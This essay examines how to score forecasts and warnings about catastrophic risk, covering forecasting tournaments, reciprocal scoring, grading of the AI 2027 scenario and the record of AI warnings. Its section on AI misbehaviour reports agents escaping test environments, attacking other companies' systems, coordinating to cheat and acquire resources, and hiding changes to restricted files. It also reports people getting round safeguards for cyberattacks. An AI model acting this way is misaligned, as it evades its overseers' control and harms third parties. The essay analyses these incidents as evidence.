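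Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that predicted current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and "no change" does well on both. The comparison therefore means that most of the forecasters' accuracy required no special insight. It doesn't show that their warnings were useless, because "no change" would miss every disaster, just as a constant forecast of "no tornado" would miss every tornado.

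Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant above roughly 84% of the others. The median also seemed slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change, but not more accurate than extending the existing trend. Taking the median helps because some people's overestimates offset others' underestimates, so it can't help much when nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

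That happened with AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests, and to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH (competition problems)** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **MMLU (exam questions in many subjects)** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **QuALITY (questions on long texts)** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
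| **Olympiad gold** | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised every time. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and if we treat them as one surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1. (An earlier forecasting experiment also found superforecasters too cautious about AI tests.)

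Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped their accuracy in AI but hurt it in climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so close.

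### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so accuracy on these questions gave no reason to prefer one view of the risks over another.

With 169 people, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.21. The result therefore makes a strong link unlikely but does not rule out a weak one. Luck also makes accuracy harder to measure. If half the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would show up as only about 0.21. The participants were also mostly good forecasters, and a link is harder to detect among people of similar skill.

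A more basic difficulty is that people who make the same forecasts for 2025 will get about the same score, however much they disagree about 2100. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the full report quoted by a reader of the announcement.

In the same discussion, a reader offered some weak evidence in the other direction. The forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting website Metaculus had both done well in another contest, and both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The reader admits that this is a handful of cases, picked from forecasters in overlapping communities.

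More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away and giving more weight to forecasters who do well. This should improve forecasts of the next milestones, but so far there is little reason to think it would also show whose forecasts for 2100 are right.

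### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. Organisers divide accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. They can score a forecast about 2100 within days by comparing it with the other team's actual median.

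Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use a simple model to explain why people might answer honestly. Let θ be the truth, *f* a person's stated forecast and *f̄* the average forecast of the others. The person wants to be right, with strength α, and also wants a prize for being close to the others, with strength π. Leaving out the cost of effort, they try to maximise

*−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)²*

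The best forecast is a weighted average of two guesses:

*f = (α × best guess of θ + π × best guess of f̄) ÷ (α + π)*

If everyone has unbiased information of the same quality, a person's best guess of what the others will say is also their best guess of the truth. Both terms then give the same number, so a person does best by answering honestly.

The result depends on that assumption. Suppose a forecaster believes that a risk is 10% but expects the others to say 1%. If they care four times as much about the prize as about being right, their best forecast is (10 + 4 × 1)/5, or 2.8%, so the score would reward conformity. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong track records have less reason to expect bias from one another. That reply is more convincing for forecasts of next month's oil price than for forecasts of human extinction.

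A forecaster might also ignore an obscure article because the other team won't have seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Forecasters could also skip the research and all win by agreeing on zero, but that stops working once they know that somebody on the other team will do the research properly.

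The method worked well in an experiment with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including temperatures, share prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery, which gave them no incentive to forecast well. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The group rewarded for matching the panel therefore did about as well as the accuracy group and better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of their forecasts, they did slightly worse than the accuracy group. However, the panel was very accurate, so predicting its answers was a good way to predict the outcomes, and nobody knows whether that would be true of a panel's answers about 2100.

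In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's forecasts, so they didn't have to disguise their beliefs to win. Those who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of risk. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median estimate was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. The corresponding medians for AI experts were 0.24% and 3%, but the top fifth of experts was only five people.

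Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, meaning they were better at predicting other people's forecasts. Hadshar and the institute think this would justify giving superforecasters' lower estimates more weight if people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting events. But superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which Hadshar and the institute mention as a reason for doubt, and a good one. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, and people from any such community would have the same advantage.

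Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their original proposal that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. Reciprocal scores can show that someone has misjudged what other people think, as the participants most worried about AI did when they overestimated everyone else's concern, but they can't show that everyone has misjudged AI.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that would shift people's beliefs about the distant future. The 2022 proposal includes a way to measure how useful such a question is. A panel estimates the long-run risk twice, once supposing that the answer to the near-term question is "yes" and once supposing "no":

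*Evidence ratio = gap between the two average estimates ÷ average spread of opinion within each case*

Suppose the panel's average risk estimate is 13% after a "yes" and 1% after a "no", with standard deviations of 6 and 2 points. The ratio is 12/4, or 3. The ratio would be close to zero for a question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The measure relies on what people say they would think, and they may react differently when the event happens.

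In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

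At the start of the debate, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

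The two groups began from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

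One of the best near-term questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

The narrowing is small partly because a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without the finding, their estimate would therefore fall only to about 0.09%. They would move less than one percentage point either way, so the gap could close much further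 only if the concerned participants became less worried.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. This is plausible, since the median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned participants. But the thousand-year question also covered lesser harms, such as a severe fall in well-being, so the broader definition may explain some of the agreement.

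The institute selected these people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. It is still discouraging that months of paid effort produced no question likely to bring the participants much closer together.

### Very small probabilities

Several of these estimates are far below 1%, and Karger says in the same interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower if it asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, because experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a bias of even three orders of magnitude would change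 the results completely. Correcting for a bias of that size would lower the superforecasters' estimate for extinction caused by AI from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

Checking such forecasts against real events is slow. Karger and colleagues suggest letting forecasters practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. A simulation can run thousands of times, so forecasters would soon learn whether their estimates were too high or too low. This practice might not make them better at judging real disasters.

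*Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, a later study with a shorter horizon, collected estimates from 110 experts and 41 superforecasters of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, a century after Hiroshima. According to Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, the experts' estimate was 5%, about half the public's and well above the superforecasters'. The participants also forecast the effects of particular policies. Experts expected regular reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch to cut the risk by 20%, and superforecasters expected a 10% cut. By the experts' estimates, the reviews would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%.

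## The record of warnings about AI so far

Warnings about AI usually combine four claims: that AI systems will reach a certain level of ability, that they will misbehave, that people will use them to do harm, and that a catastrophe will follow. As with pandemic warnings, each claim needs its own score.

By December 2026, some warnings about AI's abilities, misbehaviour and misuse could be scored against outcomes, but there were no outcomes yet for catastrophe. AI has not killed a large part of humanity, and nobody has built a system that surpasses people at everything, which is the kind most of the warnings about catastrophe concern. Neither the people who expect a catastrophe nor those who dismiss the idea have a track record on it.

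### What AI will be able to do

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the early dates all passed without it. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists many of these predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that there would be humanlike computers by about 2010.

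The site lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't give a hit rate. Also, many of the early forecasts were hopes, not warnings. I. J. Good, who devised the logarithmic score, thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. People now quote him as someone who warned of the danger early, because he added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell us how to control it. But jefftk (2026) points out in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. If "more probable than not" means 55%, Good scores 0.80 on his own rule, slightly worse than the 0.69 he would have got for 50%.

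Short-range forecasts have done much better. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. A project called AI Digest ran the survey and set the questions, about half of which were on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) related to AI research. It recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and the respondents were worried about AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%.

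| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1)** | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| **SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software)** | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| **Cybench (hacking competitions)** | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| **OSWorld (simple computer tasks)** | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| **FrontierMath (very hard mathematics)** | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

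The median forecast was off by 20 points on Cybench and 13 on OSWorld, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 47 and 48. On SWE-Bench, the median was barely better than a forecast of no change. These forecasters therefore knew something about the speed of progress, but that knowledge wasn't limited to the most worried among them. Those who expected machines to outperform humans only after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

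They did worse on questions about the wider world. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent warning. It presents a scenario that follows AI from mid-2025 through the automation of AI research to superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

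The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario, and concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication, would take 32 months and happen in late 2027.

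The 65% figure is an average of category averages, which the forecasters used because seven of their 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 would have been more flattering, at 75%. Their clearest miss was SWE-Bench, where they predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than they predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

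They judged most of their verbal predictions to be on pace, but some of these deserve little credit. For example, they predicted in the scenario that AI companies would train their models to follow a written specification, but they admit that this was already true when they published. A sceptic who expected AI to fizzle out in 2026 could therefore have made the same prediction.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the rise may come from the method, because they had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a full record should still include the SWE-Bench miss. They also found new misses. The scenario has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026 and giving them top priority, but there was no sign of this. The AI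 Futures Project called public concern its biggest predictive error, because a survey it had used to measure concern showed no increase.

Then in November the direction reversed. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. They are the people best known for predicting very fast progress, but less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. That forecast was too cautious, and its Brier score is above 0.92.

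This verdict calls for more caution than the one on SWE-Bench because the outcome is itself an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end the five-month lead would disappear. In August, the boost that AI gives to software research, a closely related quantity, was among the measures furthest behind schedule. Either AI's contribution rose very suddenly after that, or nobody can measure it well yet.

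Outsiders have graded the scenario too. A man who works on AI in Hamburg extracted 53 predictions from it and has published a status for each, with evidence for and against. AI agents gather the evidence, and he approves every change. In April 2026 the totals were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| **Confirmed** | 14 |
| **Ahead of schedule** | 3 |
| **On track** | 10 |
| **Behind** | 4 |
| **Emerging** | 13 |
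| **Not yet testable** | 9 |

He adds up the first three rows and gets 27, or 51%. Only the 14 confirmed predictions, 26% of the total, are clear hits. The larger problem is that the scale has no status for a failed prediction. A prediction that misses its date is marked "behind" and can still become "confirmed" later, so the SWE-Bench forecast never has to count as wrong. The State of AI Report, by contrast, counts its own misses, and scores 57% even with half credit for partial hits.

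The tracker found that predictions about security and government were coming true earlier than predictions about AI capabilities. Its main example is hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The tracker matches this announcement to a passage about early 2027 and counts the prediction as coming true a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches it instead to a passage about late 2025, in which training a system to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. By that match, the prediction came true a few months late. A long scenario has many passages that a grader could match to the same event, and the choice can change whether a prediction counts as early or late.

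FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had helped with the original timeline forecasts but thought the scenario far-fetched. Its judgement that events now resemble the scenario is therefore stronger evidence than praise from an admirer would be. But it concedes that it can't measure how many of the details were right.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 that described each year up to 2026. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't know the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That is impressive after four years of AI development, but the assessment is general and comes from an article launching his next scenario.

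Another former OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted in a June 2024 essay that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A scorecard published two years later rated three of his eight main claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. He had expected freely downloadable models to fade, but they were only three to six months behind the best private ones. The error matters because his advice to governments relied on the leading companies being able to keep their methods secret.

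### How AI will misbehave

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists this and later disclosures. In September OpenAI reported further breaches of its models' restrictions, and Google announced that its Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies in May. The OpenAI agents had been coordinating for months. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes to May and describes groups of agents working together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access.

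Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning about AI catastrophe for twenty years. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that almost any advanced system with a goal would try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with nearly every goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed similar arguments in a 2014 book.

In August 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run Yudkowsky's research institute, gave several of these writings to Anthropic's AI model Claude and asked how accurate or prescient each one was, and which of its claims were most clearly false. According to Muehlhauser's summary, Claude judged that Yudkowsky's 2006 essay and Bostrom's book both mostly had the problem right and the technology wrong. It found that some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, but in systems unlike those he expected. It judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant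 in a 2013 conversation.

These verdicts are useful as a reading list, but they are not a score, because Claude did not count hits and misses. Muehlhauser asked Claude to criticise its own findings but did not check them himself. He also chose the documents just after the Hugging Face attack had made them look good. All of them came from his own circle, and one was a conversation he took part in. A grader that knows about the attack will easily find passages that seem to predict it. Researchers could reduce this hindsight bias by having a model whose training ended before 2026 list each document's claims before anyone compares the claims with events.

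Omohundro's claim was specific about the kind of behaviour to expect, but he gave no date or probability, and any system that behaves well can be dismissed as not yet "advanced". How strongly the incidents support his theory depends on what rival theories predicted. The incidents count heavily against the view that language models could only produce text and never pursue anything. But many AI researchers held the more modest view that systems trained to score well on tasks will learn to cheat. That view also predicts agents that break rules to finish a task, without assuming a drive to survive.

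Some details fit one explanation, ordinary cheating or a drive for self-preservation, better than the other. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite an account in which the agents investigated their own mortality, which agents that were only cheating would have little reason to do. But in the same account, some agents sacrificed themselves, which a simple drive for self-preservation doesn't predict.

How well an incident matches the warnings also depends on what the model was told to do. FutureSearch describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted environment and emailed a researcher. The researchers had told it to try to escape, so the escape is evidence of ability but not of disobedience. A separate test matches the warnings better because the model hid changes it had made to restricted files, apparently without being told to.

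These incidents don't show how often agents escape, because companies run enormous numbers of agents and nobody has published a count of the uneventful runs. A company also has to notice an incident and decide to disclose it, so a rise in reports could mean that agents are misbehaving more or that companies are being more open.

*AI 2027* was too optimistic on two points. It predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, when one chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Its forecasters list this as a possible counterexample, since users had prompted some of it. *AI 2027* also predicted that by mid-2026 the leading company would have security good enough to stop skilled criminals. In August the forecasters doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic deserved that rating, because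 neither was secure against current AI agents.

### What people will do with AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text, and held back the full version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Journalists turned this into a claim that the program was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full version that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and no widespread harm followed.

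Nobody can credit the delay with preventing the harm, because anyone could download the program after November. The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, though a mild one, because OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible. GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of the harm OpenAI described, but later programs wrote far better and did fill parts of the internet with machine-made text.

The fears about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) in the 2024 elections were more definite. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the Forum drew attention to AI and the coming elections. Deepfakes did appear, including calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But Meta said in December that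 AI-made content was less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around that year's major elections.

Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers don't catch everything. Still, no deepfake is known to have decided a major election in 2024, so the stronger predictions failed. A co-author of *AI 2027* has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than people feared. Those who gave the warnings were right about what the technology could do but overestimated how easily it would change votes.

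Warnings about hacking have done better. In 2025 Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude to spy on roughly 30 targets, including banks, technology firms and government agencies. The BL:UF's *AᵢPOCALYPSE NOW?* (2026) reports that 80% to 90% of the operation ran without human help. Millar reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described how people had repeatedly got round its safeguards for purposes including cyberattacks, mass surveillance and work on weapons.

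These events confirm that people use AI to break into computers, but almost everyone expected that, including people who think fears of extinction are absurd, so the events are weak evidence about which camp is right. It was harder to predict how soon AI would be good at hacking, and even a worried group of forecasters underestimated performance on Cybench by 20 points.

The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so that question was void. The forecasters doubted that a model could help people with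 only basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Epoch AI thinks one could by the end of the year.

A higher rating, however, is a precaution, not a harm. Anthropic activated stricter protections for a model in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon, though it had not found that the model could. Warnings that AI companies would become worried about such weapons were correct, but the separate forecast that terrorists will kill people with such a weapon remains open.

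### Whether a catastrophe follows

The best-known prediction of catastrophe is conditional. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Nobody has built such a system, so the forecast cannot be scored yet, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is consistent with it. If somebody builds one and people survive, the forecast will have failed.

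Other warners have attached probabilities and deadlines. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and the other two forecasts come from Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*:

| | Event | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geoffrey Hinton** | AI wipes out humanity | 10% | 20 years |
| **Evan Hubinger, Anthropic** | AI kills all humans | more than 10% | about 2036 |
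| **Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research** | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement, war or the like | about 20% | November 2027 |

Hinton has also said that he thinks the risk is more than 50%, with no deadline, so his score will depend on which statement a judge picks. Shlegeris's forecast is the most useful of the three, because its deadline is soon and people could survive the event to record it. If normal life continues until November 2027, his Brier score will be 0.04, and the outcome will favour a forecast of 1% over his by only 1.2 to 1. If normal life ends by then, the outcome will favour his forecast by 20 to 1. A warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano is harder to score. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". Because of the word "potential", a year without a takeover can't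 refute the warning.

Bregman (2026) argues in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that the record already settles whom to believe. He says that one group says reasonable things and has been wrong for over ten years, while another says insane things and has been right. He used to side with the first group, so he isn't defending an old position. But he has picked the sceptics' failures and the warners' successes, and those successes were predictions about what AI can do. Someone can predict benchmark scores very well without any special knowledge of whether a superintelligence would kill people. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to their beliefs about the risks by 2100.

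The successes still matter, because a catastrophe of the kind Bregman fears requires AI systems that are very capable and act against instructions, and both conditions were in doubt ten years ago. The expectation that machines would remain stupid or obedient is no longer a reason to think AI safe, but the expectation that engineers would fix the faults in time has not yet been tested.

Expert opinion shows how widespread the worry about AI is, though it can't replace a track record. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Alexander uses the survey against critics who say the warnings are marketing. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, for example, Ball describes the destruction of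 humanity by AI as a story imposed by the AI industry. Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are equally worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't show that the warnings are true, since sincere people have predicted many disasters that never happened.

### Scoring the sceptics

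Sceptics seldom give dates or probabilities either. Bregman's main example is the commentator Ed Zitron, who kept predicting that AI would get no better and that the investment bubble could burst at any moment. AI has since improved on every benchmark in the table above, so the first prediction was wrong. Nobody can score the prediction about the bubble, because it has no deadline.

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan made a scorable prediction by betting at even odds that no AI would be able to get A grades on five of six of his university exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them that March. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who thought the risk from AI was low, had also underestimated how fast AI would improve.

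Sceptics who doubted how *useful* AI was had better results for a while. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use the AI coding tools of early 2025. *AI 2027* lowered its estimates of how much AI helps researchers, partly for this sort of reason. Sceptics could also point to the 2024 elections and to China's failure to follow its scenario. But by the end of 2025, AI revenue was almost twice what even enthusiasts had predicted.

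The fairest comparison may be between *AI 2027* and FutureSearch, because both forecast the same event, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. In April 2025 FutureSearch's median date was 2032, later than those of the scenario's authors, because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. During 2025 the scenario's authors moved their dates later, towards FutureSearch's. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for a similar milestone earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by about as much, while FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2031. In November the forecasters behind the latest update all thought that an AI able to replace the best human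 researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

Forecasters should revise their dates when new evidence arrives, though critics sometimes mock these revisions. A forecaster whose revisions all went in one direction would be more suspicious. Revisions become a problem only if people forget the earlier versions. Each published date is a separate forecast, and a judge should score all of them when the milestone arrives. So far, neither FutureSearch's forecast of 2032 nor *AI 2027*'s forecast of 2027 has failed.

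### Have the warners cried wolf?

In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said that companies kept releasing new systems, the world had not ended, and people were starting to discount the warnings. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo made the broader charge that people had expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

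The historical precedents for fears about AI are weak. A writer who sympathises with people warning about AI looked for similar fears about earlier technologies. She found Victorian doctors who thought the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers who were frightened of overhead cables after a series of fatal accidents, but no serious claim that trains or electricity would destroy humanity. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly rejected that claim, whereas AI researchers have not rejected the fears about AI.

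She also asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and nobody sent one that met her standard. This was a poor search, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were on her side of the debate. Still, critics who had such an example had good reason to send it.

She did find proposals for regulation that look excessive in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, placed models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations in a class that might threaten human existence if they went badly wrong. Meta had already published a model trained with more than that, and it did no such harm. She insists that asking for a precaution is different from predicting a disaster, and she is right, because a government can sensibly guard against a 1% risk. But the public hears both as alarm, and if people who warn about AI repeatedly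 ask for emergency measures against systems that prove harmless, listeners will reasonably think less of their judgement.

False alarms may not be the main reason people ignore the warnings. Wennerberg, who takes no side on whether the warnings are true, blames the way the warners talk. He complains that Hubinger mentioned the possible death of everyone as if it were a fun fact, and that Shlegeris surrounded his 20% figure with dry qualifications. The audience at a book talk laughed when Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with campaigners against extinction.

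Warners accused of crying wolf can reply that few of their predictions of catastrophe have failed, but this is largely because they made so few that could fail. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when he expects superintelligence. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Warners shouldn't claim a hit when a chatbot misbehaves if their warnings were too vague to be counted as false alarms.

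Some people who warn about AI have now made predictions that could count against them. The writer who searched for failed predictions said that if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appears within ten years, by about the start of 2035, it will be fair to say that her side cried wolf. The latest forecasts from the *AI 2027* team can be checked much sooner. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows it down.

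## How a track record should affect a decision

People usually have to decide whether to act on a warning before anyone can score it. That decision should depend on the warner's record, but also on how much the precaution costs, how well it works and how likely the danger seemed before the warning.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and completely prevents a loss of *L*. Someone who takes it pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take it loses *L* if the disaster comes, so if the probability is *p*, the average loss is *pL*. The precaution is worthwhile when *C* is less than *pL*, or

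*p > C/L*

Meteorologists' cost-loss rule is to take a precaution when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 200, the threshold is 0.5%. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to the early twentieth century and cites studies that put the threshold at 2–5% for fruit growers and 12.5% for gritting winter roads.

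Few precautions work completely. If one removes only a share *e* of the expected loss, the threshold rises to *C/eL*, so a precaution that works a quarter of the time is worthwhile only above 2%. Precautions can also do harm, as the 1976 swine flu vaccine did. If the precaution has a probability *d* of causing a different loss *M*, the rule becomes

*p > (C + dM)/eL*

With a 0.5% chance of a side effect that costs 100, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to 3%.

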